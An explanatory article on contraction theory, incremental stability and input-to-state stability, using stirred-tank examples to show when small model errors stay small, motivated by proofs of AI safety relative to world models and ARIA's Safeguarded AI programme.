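# Contraction, incremental stability and small-gain conditions: when small unmodelled differences stay small

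## What does a world model leave out, and why might that matter?

Contraction, incremental stability and small-gain conditions are tools from control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how systems change over time and how to steer them. They all concern whether two copies of a system that start slightly apart, or receive slightly different pushes, will drift together, stay about as far apart or separate further. Anyone who proves something about a model and wants the result to hold for the real system needs to know this, because the model and the real system are also near-copies.

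### State, model and model error

The *state* of a stirred tank in a chemical plant is everything about it now that, together with inputs from outside, determines what it does next. This includes the temperature and composition of the liquid at every point, the speed of the stirrer and the wear on the valves. A *trajectory* is the path that the state follows over time from a given start and under given inputs. Nobody can write down the tank's full state, so an engineer might model only the average temperature and how it responds to coolant. The average temperature is then a *coarse variable*, one that the model tracks. *Fine variables* are whatever the model ignores, such as hot and cold pockets and deposits on the wall.

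If an AI system works the coolant valve, a rule of this kind is a small *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings change, including the effects of the AI system's actions. AI researchers mostly use the term for much larger models that a neural network learns from data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from state to state, built with finite computing resources. Under that definition, even the best-engineered world model leaves out detail, and so has fine variables, because physical processes involve far more computation than any machine can reproduce.

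To measure how far a model is from reality, we need a *metric*, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of states. The distance must be zero only between a state and itself, the same in both directions, and never greater than the total distance when going through a third state. For the tank, the metric can be the temperature difference in degrees. For two strings of text of equal length, it can be the number of characters that differ. The choice of metric matters because two states can be close in one metric and far apart in another.

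The last piece of vocabulary is the *model error*, $d$. Write $x$ for the coarse variables, $z$ for the fine ones and $u$ for the inputs. In the real system the coarse variables change at a rate $F(x,z,u)$, which depends on the fine detail. The model has only $f(x,u)$. The model error is the gap between them at each moment,

$$d = F(x,z,u) - f(x,u), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \dot{x} = f(x,u) + d.$$

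For a model that moves in steps, the corresponding equation is $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + d_k$. Suppose the tank is at 70 degrees and the model predicts 70 degrees a minute later, but a hot pocket that reacts slightly faster than the rest brings the true average to 70.001. Then $d_k$ for that minute is 0.001 degrees. This is the model's error over a single step that starts from the tank's real state. The gap that builds up between the model and the real tank over a long run can be far larger than this or hardly larger at all.

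Control theorists routinely write the real system this way. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, adds a term $d(x,t)$ to the model's equation and examines how far the disturbed trajectory can stray. *Tube MPC for Bilinear Koopman Models using Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2026), on controllers that plan with an approximate model, treats the modelling error as unknown but confined to a fixed, bounded set that contains zero. The theorems depend on a number $D$ that the size of $d$ never exceeds. They take $D$ as given, so somebody has to supply it from measurement or from an argument about the physics.

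### Safety proofs relative to a model

The gap between model and reality matters especially for one proposal in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the serious failures. They want a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the AI system can still be dangerous even when the proof is correct.

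Dalrymple and colleagues do not ask for a model of everything. The world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", they write, and the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI system will operate. But their definition does demand that the world model cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximate them. To over-approximate is to allow for everything the real system might do and perhaps more besides, so that a proof covering all the allowed behaviours covers the real ones. They suggest doing this for people, whom no readable model is likely to predict accurately: the model lists a whole set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check every one. (They also grant that chaotic dynamics might put an accurate enough model out of reach, and reply partly by having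 the model carry its own uncertainty.)

How much we know about $d$ varies enormously between the kinds of world model they consider. On their scale of increasing safety, Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, for which there may be no proved bound on $d$. At Level 4, the model has been formally verified as a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws, meaning that it is simpler than the full physics but tied to it by a stated rule, so that results about the model carry over. They admit that this would take an immense amount of computation.

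Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme in this spirit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59m. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected. ARIA stopped selecting a team to receive £18m for developing specialised machine learning, because many of the capabilities would probably arrive soon anyway. It chose instead to widen its mathematical toolkit beyond the control of cyber-physical systems (software coupled to physical processes) to include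 software and hardware verification and other areas.

In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, moves the £18m into the toolkit and judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first target for verification is now cybersecurity. Later targets are concurrent and distributed software, code checked against models of the hardware it runs on, embedded systems, and cyber-physical systems in areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, and by December 2026 its *Safeguarded AI* funding page was inviting proposals for security-critical software components with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would then attack the components. World models are still part of the programme, and ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the theory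 teams the goal of formally modelling, and soundly over-approximating, a wide range of domains. But the first proofs will concern software, where a tiny difference between two states often leads to completely different behaviour, so arguments that small errors stay small are harder to apply there than to tanks and power grids.

### Three fates of a small error

Over-approximation can make a model too loose to prove safety, and how loose it becomes depends on the dynamics. Suppose an engineer has shown that $d$ never exceeds $D$ in size. The engineer can then loosen the tank model to permit any next temperature within $D$ of the predicted one, so that the permitted values are sure to include the real average. But the permitted range may widen at every step, and if it reaches the safety limit, the proof fails even if the real tank would never reach that limit.

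How fast the range widens follows from a short calculation. Start the model and the real system in the same coarse state, give them the same inputs, and let $e_k$ be the distance between them after $k$ steps. Two things feed the distance at the next step. The model's rule acts on two slightly different states and multiplies the gap between them by at most some factor $a$ (mathematicians call the smallest such factor the Lipschitz constant of the rule). Then a fresh model error of at most $D$ comes on top:

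$$e_{k+1} \le a\,e_k + D.$$

Starting from $e_0 = 0$, this gives $e_1 \le D$, then $e_2 \le aD + D$, and in general

$$e_k \le D\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1}) = D\,\frac{1-a^k}{1-a},$$

or simply $kD$ when $a = 1$. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, prove this for learned world models and rightly call it classical. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a version for models that predict probabilities instead of single outcomes.

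Now let $D$ be 0.001 and take the worst case, in which the error added at each step is always as large as possible and in the same direction, so that $e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + 0.001$. In the tank, the added error is a thousandth of a degree every minute.

| Steps | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.050 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.100 | 137.8 |

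With $a = 0.9$, the tank has a cooling jacket that removes a tenth of any excess heat each minute. The gap grows until the tenth removed each minute equals the thousandth of a degree added, then stays at 0.01 degrees. With $a = 1$, the tank is perfectly insulated. Old errors neither shrink nor grow, so they add up to a tenth of a degree after 100 minutes and a full degree after 1,000. With $a = 1.1$, the liquid reacts faster as it warms and gives off extra heat faster than the coolant can carry it away. The calculated gap reaches 138 degrees after 100 minutes. A real tank would not get that far, since the reactants would run out and the simple rule would break down well before then, but the figure shows that the model is no longer useful for predicting the temperature.

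After ten minutes, the three columns still differ by at most a hundredth of a degree, so a short test would barely distinguish them.

Making the model more accurate helps surprisingly little with the third tank. Suppose the proof leaves a margin of half a degree. With $a = 1.1$ and an error of 0.001 per step, the gap exceeds that margin at step 42. With a model a thousand times more accurate, the gap exceeds it at step 114. In the insulated tank, the same improvement delays this from about step 500 to about step 500,000. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) attributes the growth to the same cause, because a model that runs on its own predictions repeatedly applies its rule to an input that is already slightly off. It adds that a factor above one is typical for control tasks with locally expansive dynamics, such as a robot handling objects.

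Still, $a$ is only an upper limit on how much a gap can grow. A factor above one removes the guarantee that a factor below one gives, but it doesn't mean the gap will grow. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) studied models that represent a world as a network of nodes, and estimated the amplification factor on seven kinds of network. The factor ranged from 8.7 to 224.9, so errors could have grown rapidly on all seven. But only 5 of 21 runs diverged, and none of those were on the network with the largest factor.

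Measurements can suggest whether small differences stay small in a learned model. Bhand and Joshi ran a learned model for 20 steps from pairs of states, divided each pair's final distance by its initial distance, and reported the ratio that 95% of pairs stayed below. With a training term that rewards consistent long-range prediction, they reduced this value to about 1.01 for a model of drifting handwritten digits. It stayed near 1.74 for a simulated pendulum and near 3.2 for a pole balanced on a cart, or roughly 3% and 6% growth per step if the growth is even. They acknowledge that a percentile from a sample is not a proof, and it describes the learned model, which may differ from the system it imitates. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a model trained for a control task will keep small differences small by default.

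Small errors in a model's dynamics are a real danger in systems that magnify differences, but not in all nonlinear systems. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, the philosophers of science Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) take a more pessimistic view. They distinguish a slightly wrong starting state from "structural model error", where the dynamics of the model differ from those of the target, and argue that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to give predictions fit for decisions. The rule $x_{k+1} = 0.9 \sin x_k$ is a counterexample. It is nonlinear, but it never multiplies the gap between two states by more than 0.9, so an error of 0.001 per step can never build up to more than 0.01.

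### Two different dangers

Suppose the plant's specification requires the average temperature to stay below 80 degrees, and the verifier has shown that it never exceeds 79.5 in the model. Hot pockets that the model ignores could speed up the reaction, add heat, and push the real average past 80. The average is a coarse variable that the model tracks, so a proof that the gap $e_k$ always stays below half a degree would rule out this failure.

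The average could also follow the model perfectly while a pocket near the wall reaches 120 degrees and the product there decomposes into something poisonous. The harm is then in the fine variables, so every statement about the average remains true and a tighter bound on $e_k$ would not help. Dalrymple and colleagues try to address this problem by requiring that the model describe the world finely enough to express the specification, but somebody must still work out in advance which details could hurt people. As they point out, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law.

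*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes a related distinction between a state that is sufficient for a task and one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in the variable that determines which action is safe. In the survey's example, a robot is approaching a hidden obstacle, but its internal state no longer records where the obstacle is. The model therefore predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot has no time left to stop. The model could still predict the robot's own position to the millimetre until impact.

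A single hot pocket can contaminate the product first and heat the rest of the tank later, and these dangers need different remedies. To keep a coarse variable within its limit, an engineer needs a bound on $d$ and a reason why the dynamics do not amplify it. Preventing harm in the pocket itself requires including the pocket's temperature in the model, or proving that it stays close to the average while the average is within its limit.

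## When do any two trajectories of a system converge?

The tank with the cooling jacket kept its error small because its rule multiplied every gap by 0.9. In a system with several interacting variables, nobody can read such a factor off the equations, and it may differ from one state to another. Contraction theory offers a test that needs only the derivatives of the equations. Suppose for now that there is no model error. Two copies of a system obey the same equations, receive the same inputs and differ only in where they start. (The rate at which they converge later determines how far a disturbance can push them apart.)

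### The contraction condition

Write the system as $\dot{x} = f(x,t)$, where the dependence on time $t$ takes care of any inputs. Let one trajectory be at $x$ and another at $x+\delta$, with $\delta$ a very small vector. The gap changes at the rate $f(x+\delta,t) - f(x,t)$, which for small $\delta$ is $J\delta$. Here $J$ is the *Jacobian*, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$, or how strongly the rate of change of variable $i$ responds to a small change in variable $j$. So

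$$\dot{\delta} = J(x,t)\,\delta.$$

This equation is linear in $\delta$ even when $f$ is not linear in $x$, which is most of the attraction of the method.

To give $\delta$ a length, choose a symmetric matrix $M(x,t)$ and let the squared length be $\delta^{\top} M \delta$. The matrix has to be *positive definite*, meaning that this number is positive for every $\delta$ except zero. With $M = I$, the identity matrix, it is the ordinary squared length. Other choices count some directions more heavily than others, and the weighting can vary with place and time. The product rule gives

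$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\delta^{\top} M \delta\right) = \delta^{\top}\left(\dot{M} + MJ + J^{\top}M\right)\delta,$$

where $\dot{M}$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the trajectory. Now suppose that for some $\alpha > 0$, at every state and every time,

$$\dot{M} + MJ + J^{\top}M \preceq -2\alpha M.$$

The sign $\preceq$ means that, for every $\delta$, multiplying by $\delta^{\top}$ on the left and $\delta$ on the right gives a number no larger for the left side than for the right side. The squared length then falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha t}$, and the length at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. This inequality is the contraction condition, $\alpha$ is the contraction rate, and control theorists call $M$ a *contraction metric* because it defines distance.

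The test is easy to apply in one dimension. The system $\dot{x} = -x + 0.5\sin x$ has the Jacobian $J = -1 + 0.5\cos x$, which always lies between $-1.5$ and $-0.5$. With $M = 1$, the condition is $2J \le -2\alpha$, which holds for $\alpha = 0.5$, so the system contracts at rate 0.5. Two trajectories that start 2 apart are therefore at most $2e^{-5} \approx 0.013$ apart after ten units of time. No better rate is possible, because $J = -0.5$ at $x = 0$, the point to which every trajectory converges.

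With 1.5 in place of 0.5, the system has three resting points, at 0 and roughly $\pm 1.5$. Two copies at different resting points stay there, so no choice of $M$ can make the system contract.

### Choosing the metric

With more than one variable, a system can fail the test in the ordinary metric and pass it in another. Take $\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + 4x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2$, in which the second variable feeds the first. The Jacobian is the constant matrix

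$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A + A^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 4 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $M = I$, the condition requires every eigenvalue of $A + A^{\top}$ to be negative. The eigenvalues are 2 and $-6$, so the condition fails, and the gap between two copies of the system can grow before it shrinks. If the copies agree in $x_1$ and differ by 1 in $x_2$, the gap after time $t$ is $(4te^{-t},\, e^{-t})$. Its length starts at 1, peaks at 1.52 just before $t=1$, and then declines.

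Now divide the first coordinate by 8, so that $y_1 = x_1/8$ and $\dot{y}_1 = -y_1 + 0.5x_2$. The 4 in the matrix becomes 0.5, the eigenvalues of the new sum are $-1.5$ and $-2.5$, and the system contracts at rate 0.75. Rescaling this way is the same as keeping the original coordinates and choosing

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1/64 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rescaled distance is always between one eighth of the ordinary distance and the ordinary distance itself, so the ordinary gap at time $t$ is at most $8e^{-0.75t}$ times the initial gap. The factor of 8 is larger than necessary, since no gap in this system grows by more than a factor of 1.6. Dividing by a larger number $c$ improves the rate to $1 - 2/c$ but also raises the factor in the bound from 8 to $c$. With $c = 80$, the rate is 0.975, but the bound allows the gap to grow eightyfold at first.

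For a mass on a spring with friction, the natural squared length is the energy, $\tfrac12 kx^2 + \tfrac12 mv^2$, where $x$ is position, $v$ velocity, $k$ stiffness and $m$ mass. This length does not always shrink, because friction removes no energy when $v = 0$. Simpson-Porco and Bullo, in *Contraction Theory on Riemannian Manifolds*, add a small multiple of $xv$ to the energy, which gives a length that shrinks in every state.

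Negative eigenvalues of $J$ guarantee eventual convergence when $J$ is constant, but not when it changes along the trajectory. For example, $A$ and its transpose, in which the first variable feeds the second instead, both have eigenvalues of $-1$. If the system alternates between them every unit of time, a gap in the worst direction grows by a factor of 2.4 over each full cycle. The contraction condition rules this out because a single metric $M$, with its own changes included through $\dot{M}$, must satisfy the condition at all times.

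A metric that changes with time can make an unstable system appear to contract. The system $\dot{x} = x$ drives trajectories apart, but with $M = e^{-4t}$ we get $\dot{M} + 2M = -2M$, so it seems to contract at rate 1. This happens because $M$ decays faster than the squared gap between trajectories grows. To prevent this, $M$ must stay between fixed limits, $\underline{m}I \preceq M \preceq \overline{m}I$ with $\underline{m} > 0$. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, point out that the best-known definition of contraction in discrete time does not state both limits explicitly, and that without the lower one an unstable system can satisfy the definition. Converting back to ordinary distance introduces a factor of $\sqrt{\overline{m}/\underline{m}}$, which is the 8 in the earlier example.

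### From tiny gaps to large ones

So far the argument covers only infinitesimal gaps. To extend it to two trajectories that start far apart, we join their starting points by a smooth curve and let every point on the curve move along its own trajectory. After time $t$, the curve has moved and bent, but it still joins the two trajectories.

Label the points of the curve by a number $\mu$ that runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. The length of the curve in the metric $M$ is

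$$L(t) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \mu}\right)^{\top} M \,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \mu}}\; d\mu.$$

Each tiny piece of the curve joins two neighbouring trajectories, so its length shrinks at rate $\alpha$ or faster, and the length of the whole curve satisfies $L(t) \le e^{-\alpha t}L(0)$. The distance between the end points is the length of the shortest curve between them, so it cannot exceed $L(t)$. If the original curve was the shortest, the distance between the two trajectories at time $t$ is at most $e^{-\alpha t}$ times the initial distance.

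The condition has to hold everywhere the curve goes, not just along the two trajectories. Engineers can often verify it only in part of the state space, and Simpson-Porco and Bullo list the requirements for such a region. Trajectories that start in the region must stay there and continue for all time. Any two points in the region must also have a curve between them that stays inside it and is at most $K$ times as long as the distance between them, for some fixed $K$. In a horseshoe-shaped region whose tips are 1 unit apart, the path round the bend might be 5 units long. Then $K$ is 5, and the bound becomes $5e^{-\alpha t}$ times the initial distance.

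### Matrix measures and discrete steps

Squared lengths of the form $\delta^{\top}M\delta$ are convenient but not compulsory. For a network of tanks it may be more natural to measure a gap by its largest coordinate, or by the sum of the sizes of all its coordinates. Over a short time $h$, a gap $\delta$ becomes roughly $(I + hJ)\delta$. The *matrix measure* of $J$, also known as its logarithmic norm, is the fastest rate at which any gap can begin to grow:

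$$\mu(J) = \lim_{h\to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hJ\| - 1}{h},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector in the chosen norm. Unlike a norm, $\mu$ can be negative. If $\mu(J) \le -\alpha$ everywhere, the system contracts at rate $\alpha$ in that norm. The measure is simple to compute in the usual norms, as the matrix $A$ from above shows.

| Length of a gap | Formula for $\mu(A)$ | Original units | First coordinate divided by 8 |
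|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | largest eigenvalue of $(A + A^{\top})/2$ | 1 | −0.75 |
| Largest coordinate | largest row total: diagonal entry plus sizes of the others | 3 | −0.5 |
| Sum of coordinates | largest column total, formed in the same way | 3 | −0.5 |

Row and column totals need no eigenvalues, which helps with large systems, though here they give a slower rate.

An equivalent test needs no derivatives, so it can be used for systems with kinks, such as a valve that can open no further. With Euclidean distance, it requires $(x-y)^{\top}(f(x)-f(y)) \le -\alpha\|x-y\|^2$ for every pair of states $x$ and $y$. In *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, Davydov and Bullo (2024) found eight identical or nearly identical conditions of this type under different names, and they suspect that many researchers use contraction theory without recognising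 it.

For a system that moves in steps, $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k)$, a tiny gap becomes $J_k\delta$ after one step. The condition is then

$$J_k^{\top} M_{k+1} J_k \preceq a^2 M_k, \qquad a < 1,$$

and each step multiplies every distance by at most $a$. This is the factor $a$ from the tanks, but now in whatever metric makes it smallest. A continuous system that contracts at rate $\alpha$, observed once every $h$ units of time, has $a = e^{-\alpha h}$. The tank that loses a tenth of any excess heat per minute therefore corresponds to a contraction rate of about 0.105 per minute.

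Davydov and Bullo trace the whole subject to a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922. If a rule multiplies every distance by at most $a < 1$, it has exactly one *fixed point*, a state that it leaves unchanged, and repeated use of the rule leads there from any start. The proof is short. If the first step covers a distance $s$, the second covers at most $as$, the third at most $a^2s$, and so on, so the whole journey is no longer than $s/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.9$ and a first step of 1 degree, the tank can never end up more than 10 degrees from where it began. The steps become so short that the states must close in on a limit, and that limit is the fixed point. There cannot be two fixed points, because the rule would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. (The space must also have no missing points. Halving a positive number again and again leads towards zero, which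 is not a positive number.)

### One resting point, one rhythm, no memory

Banach's theorem also applies to contracting continuous systems. If the system's equations do not depend on time, all its trajectories converge exponentially to a single equilibrium. To prove this, Simpson-Porco and Bullo consider the rule that takes each state to the state a fixed time later. If that time is long enough, the rule shrinks every distance by a constant factor, so it has exactly one fixed point, which is an equilibrium of the system. The proof does not require knowing where the equilibrium is.

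If the inputs repeat with period $T$, say because the coolant is warmer every afternoon, the same reasoning applies to the rule that advances the system by exactly $T$. Its fixed point is a state to which the system returns after one period. The system therefore has a single periodic response, with the same period as the input, and every trajectory approaches it. Nonlinear systems that do not contract may instead respond with twice the input's period or never settle into a repeating pattern.

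The effect of a contracting system's starting state also fades over time. If two tanks with $a = 0.9$ begin 20 degrees apart, after 100 minutes they differ by about 0.0005 degrees, too little for an ordinary thermometer to show which one started hotter. This fading is desirable in a tank but not in a computer's memory, which has to preserve its stored data.

Some quantities also cannot contract everywhere. The possible angles of a wheel, for example, form a circle. A closed curve that goes once around this circle will still go once around it however the system moves the curve's points, so its length cannot shrink to zero, as contraction would require. Simpson-Porco and Bullo show more generally that no system contracts globally on a closed, finite space without edges. A pendulum that can swing over the top or a vehicle that can face any direction can therefore contract only within part of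 its range.

Davydov and Bullo argue that contraction is nonetheless more common than people think. They cite a theorem that any system with an exponentially stable equilibrium contracts, in a suitable metric, throughout the region from which trajectories reach that equilibrium. But the metric might be very hard to compute, and its $\overline{m}/\underline{m}$ could be so large that the resulting bound is useless in ordinary units.

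### From Demidovich to incremental stability

Soviet mathematicians were calling systems "convergent" by the 1950s. Pavlov and van de Wouw (2017), in *Convergent Systems*, explain that the term at first covered only systems whose equations repeat in time, until Boris Demidovich extended it to arbitrary time dependence. In the 1960s Demidovich also gave a simple test, which is the contraction condition with a constant matrix in place of $M(x,t)$:

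$$PJ + J^{\top}P \preceq -Q, \qquad P, Q \text{ positive definite.}$$

The example with the factor of 8 passes this test. In 1998 Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine let the metric vary with state and time in *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems*, the paper that gave the field its name. They took inspiration from fluid mechanics, where it is natural to follow the gap between neighbouring particles.

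Much of this was older than Lohmiller and Slotine knew. Jouffroy, in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis*, finds most of the results in a 1949 paper by D. C. Lewis, including the one on the single periodic response. George Seifert rediscovered some of them in 1958 and acknowledged Lewis's priority in a note soon afterwards. Zdzisław Opial apparently missed the note and published similar results in 1960. In Jouffroy's view, the 1998 paper mainly changed the emphasis. The earlier authors studied the lengths of curves, whereas Lohmiller and Slotine concentrated on the equation $\dot\delta = J\delta$, which let engineers use their existing tools for linear systems.

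Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, approached the question from a different tradition. The aim was a theory of how trajectories behave relative to one another that would fit with input-to-state stability, which concerns how far inputs can push a system from a fixed resting point. In this tradition, a system is *incrementally asymptotically stable* if

$$\|x(t) - y(t)\| \le \beta\big(\|x(t_0) - y(t_0)\|,\; t - t_0\big)$$

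for any two trajectories $x$ and $y$. The function $\beta$ must increase with the initial gap, equal zero when that gap is zero, and fall to zero as time passes.

Contraction is the special case in which $\beta$ decays exponentially. Tran and colleagues prove that, for discrete-time systems with differentiable equations, the gaps between trajectories shrink exponentially if and only if a contraction metric exists. They also give a system whose trajectories converge more slowly, $x_{k+1} = x_k/\sqrt{x_k^2+1}$. A trajectory starting from 1 takes 99 steps to reach 0.1 and 9,999 steps to reach 0.01.

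### Converging to one trajectory or to each other

If every trajectory approaches the same steady behaviour, it may seem obvious that any two trajectories approach each other. In the long run they do, but they may separate a long way first. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* has the example

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1^2 - x_2.$$

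Every trajectory's distance from the origin falls exactly as $e^{-t}$. But near the state $(0,5)$, the Jacobian has a 4 in its top left corner, so a small difference in $x_1$ initially grows at rate 4. Two trajectories that start there with values of $x_1$ differing by 0.01 are almost eleven times as far apart after 1.6 units of time, even though both are much closer to the origin.

Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller (2013), in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability*, construct a uniformly convergent system that is not incrementally stable. They call a system uniformly convergent if exactly one solution stays bounded over all past and future time, and every other solution approaches it at a rate that depends only on the initial distance between them. In their example, trajectories spiral in towards the bounded solution. At a distance $r > 1$ from it, they obey $\dot{r} = -r$ and circle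 at an angular speed of $r^2$. Suppose one trajectory starts at a distance of 100 and another at 100.05. The outer one circles slightly faster, and after half a unit of time it is half a turn ahead. The trajectories are then on opposite sides of the centre, each about 61 units from it, so the gap between them has grown from 0.05 to 121. Starting further out makes this growth larger without limit, so no single $\beta$ can cover every case.

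A milder example is $\dot{x} = -x$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, with the speed capped at 1 outside that range. All trajectories converge to zero, but two that start at 1,000 and 1,001 move at the same speed at first, so they stay exactly 1 apart for 999 units of time.

A system can also be incrementally stable without being convergent. In $\dot{x} = t - x$, the gap between any two solutions shrinks as $e^{-t}$, so the system is incrementally stable and contracts at rate 1. But every solution approaches $t - 1$ and so grows without bound, which means the system is not convergent. A tank would behave like this while its coolant warmed by one degree every minute. This matters for a safety proof because the gap between two copies of a system can keep shrinking while both go past the safety limit.

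Both counterexamples need unlimited room. Rüffer and colleagues prove that on a closed, bounded region that trajectories never leave, uniform convergence and incremental stability are equivalent. Over the whole state space, an incrementally stable system is convergent if such a region exists somewhere within it, or if $f(t,0)$ is always small enough. Going from convergence to incremental stability takes a stronger assumption. It is enough that some fixed quadratic distance between two states never grows, and that it strictly shrinks whenever at least one of them is far from the origin. (Demidovich's test, together with any bound at all on $f(t,0)$, gives both properties at once.)

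Real tanks and power grids operate within bounded regions, where the equivalence applies, but the distinction still matters in practice. The equivalence guarantees only that some $\beta$ exists, and that $\beta$ may permit enormous temporary growth. For example, the spiral system is incrementally stable when confined to within 101 units of its steady solution, yet a gap of 0.05 can grow to 121 before it shrinks. To rule out such growth, an engineer needs a specific metric, a rate, and a modest value of $\overline{m}/\underline{m}$.

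## How large can the effect of unmodelled detail become?

Two copies of a contracting system converge if they obey the same equations, but a model and the real system never obey exactly the same ones. The model error $d$ continually pushes the real system away from the predicted path, so the gap between them settles at a level that depends on the size of the error and how fast the system contracts. Control theorists have two definitions of stability under a persistent disturbance. The better-known one concerns the distance from a resting point and is too weak for comparing a model with reality.

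### Input-to-state stability

Take the system $\dot{x} = -x + u$, which rests at zero when the input $u$ is zero. For every start and every input,

$$|x(t)| \le e^{-t}|x(0)| + \sup_{s \le t}|u(s)|,$$

where the last term is the largest size that the input has reached so far. The effect of the start fades. The effect of the input does not, but it never exceeds the input itself.

In 1989 Eduardo Sontag extended this kind of estimate to nonlinear systems. A system is *input-to-state stable* (ISS) if there are two functions $\beta$ and $\gamma$ such that, for every start and every bounded input,

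$$|x(t)| \le \beta\big(|x(0)|,\,t\big) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{s \le t}|u(s)|\Big).$$

Control theorists call these *comparison functions*. The function $\gamma$ must be of class $\mathcal{K}$, which means it is continuous, zero at zero and strictly increasing, so a small input can have only a small lasting effect. The function $\beta$ must be of class $\mathcal{KL}$, as in the definition of incremental stability, so it grows with the starting distance and decays to zero over time. In the example, $\beta(s,t) = se^{-t}$ and $\gamma(s) = s$.

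*Stability and stabilization*, a survey of how disturbances affect controlled systems, justifies using comparison functions instead of simpler constant factors on the grounds that stability should not depend on the choice of coordinates. A bound with comparison functions keeps its form if we replace $x$ by its cube root, for example, but a bound with constant factors may not.

A system can be stable without inputs and still fail this test. The survey's example is $\dot{x} = -x + (x^2+1)u$. When $u = 0$, every trajectory decays to zero, but when $u = 1$, a state that starts at zero reaches infinity in about 2.4 units of time. Even an input that decays to zero can make the state grow without bound. For example, if $u = 1/\sqrt{2t+2}$ and $x(0) = \sqrt2$, then $x(t) = \sqrt{2t+2}$.

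This equation arises in ordinary control design. To stabilise $\dot{x} = x + (x^2+1)u$, an engineer might choose the control that cancels the unstable part and leaves $\dot{x} = -x$. Any disturbance $v$ to that control is then multiplied by $x^2+1$, as above. Adding $-x$ to the control gives $\dot{x} = -2x - x^3 + (x^2+1)v$, which is ISS, and a constant disturbance of 1 now moves the resting point only to about 0.57. Both designs would settle at zero in tests without disturbances.

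### Both runs bounded, but far apart

In the system $\dot{x} = -x^3 + xu$, if the input never exceeds $U$ in size, the state moves towards zero whenever $x^2 > U$, so it ends up within $\sqrt{U}$ of zero. The system is input-to-state stable (ISS), and the gain $\gamma(s) = \sqrt{s}$ bounds the lasting effect of the input.

Two runs with $u = 1$ start at 0.001 and $-0.001$. Near zero the equation is almost $\dot{x} = x$, so both states move away from zero, and after ten units of time they are within about 0.001 of 1 and $-1$. The gap has grown from 0.002 to almost 2. This is consistent with ISS, which for an input of 1 guarantees only that each run ends up within 1 of zero.

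A model error can cause the same separation even when the model and the real system start in the same state. With $u = 1$, a model that starts at exactly zero stays there forever. If the real system also starts at zero but has a constant extra push of 0.001, it ends up near 1.

The property that rules this out compares two runs, $x$ with input $u$ and $y$ with input $v$. A system has *incremental input-to-state stability* (incremental ISS) if, for all pairs of starts and inputs,

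$$|x(t) - y(t)| \le \beta\big(|x(0)-y(0)|,\,t\big) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{s \le t}|u(s)-v(s)|\Big),$$

with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ of the same classes as before. When the inputs are equal the last term vanishes and the runs must converge. That is the incremental stability of the previous section, and the two runs that end at 1 and $-1$ violate it.

*A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a system in the plane that shows the difference even more clearly. At each step the state moves a fixed proportion closer to the origin and rotates about it by a fixed angle, anticlockwise in the right half of the plane and clockwise in the left half. Suppose the state moves 1% closer and rotates 0.1 radians at each step. Without disturbances, every run converges to the origin, and a disturbance of size $U$ per step can keep the state no further than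 $100U$ from it. But two runs that start one unit below the origin, 0.001 to either side of the dividing line, go up opposite sides and are 1.72 apart after 15 steps.

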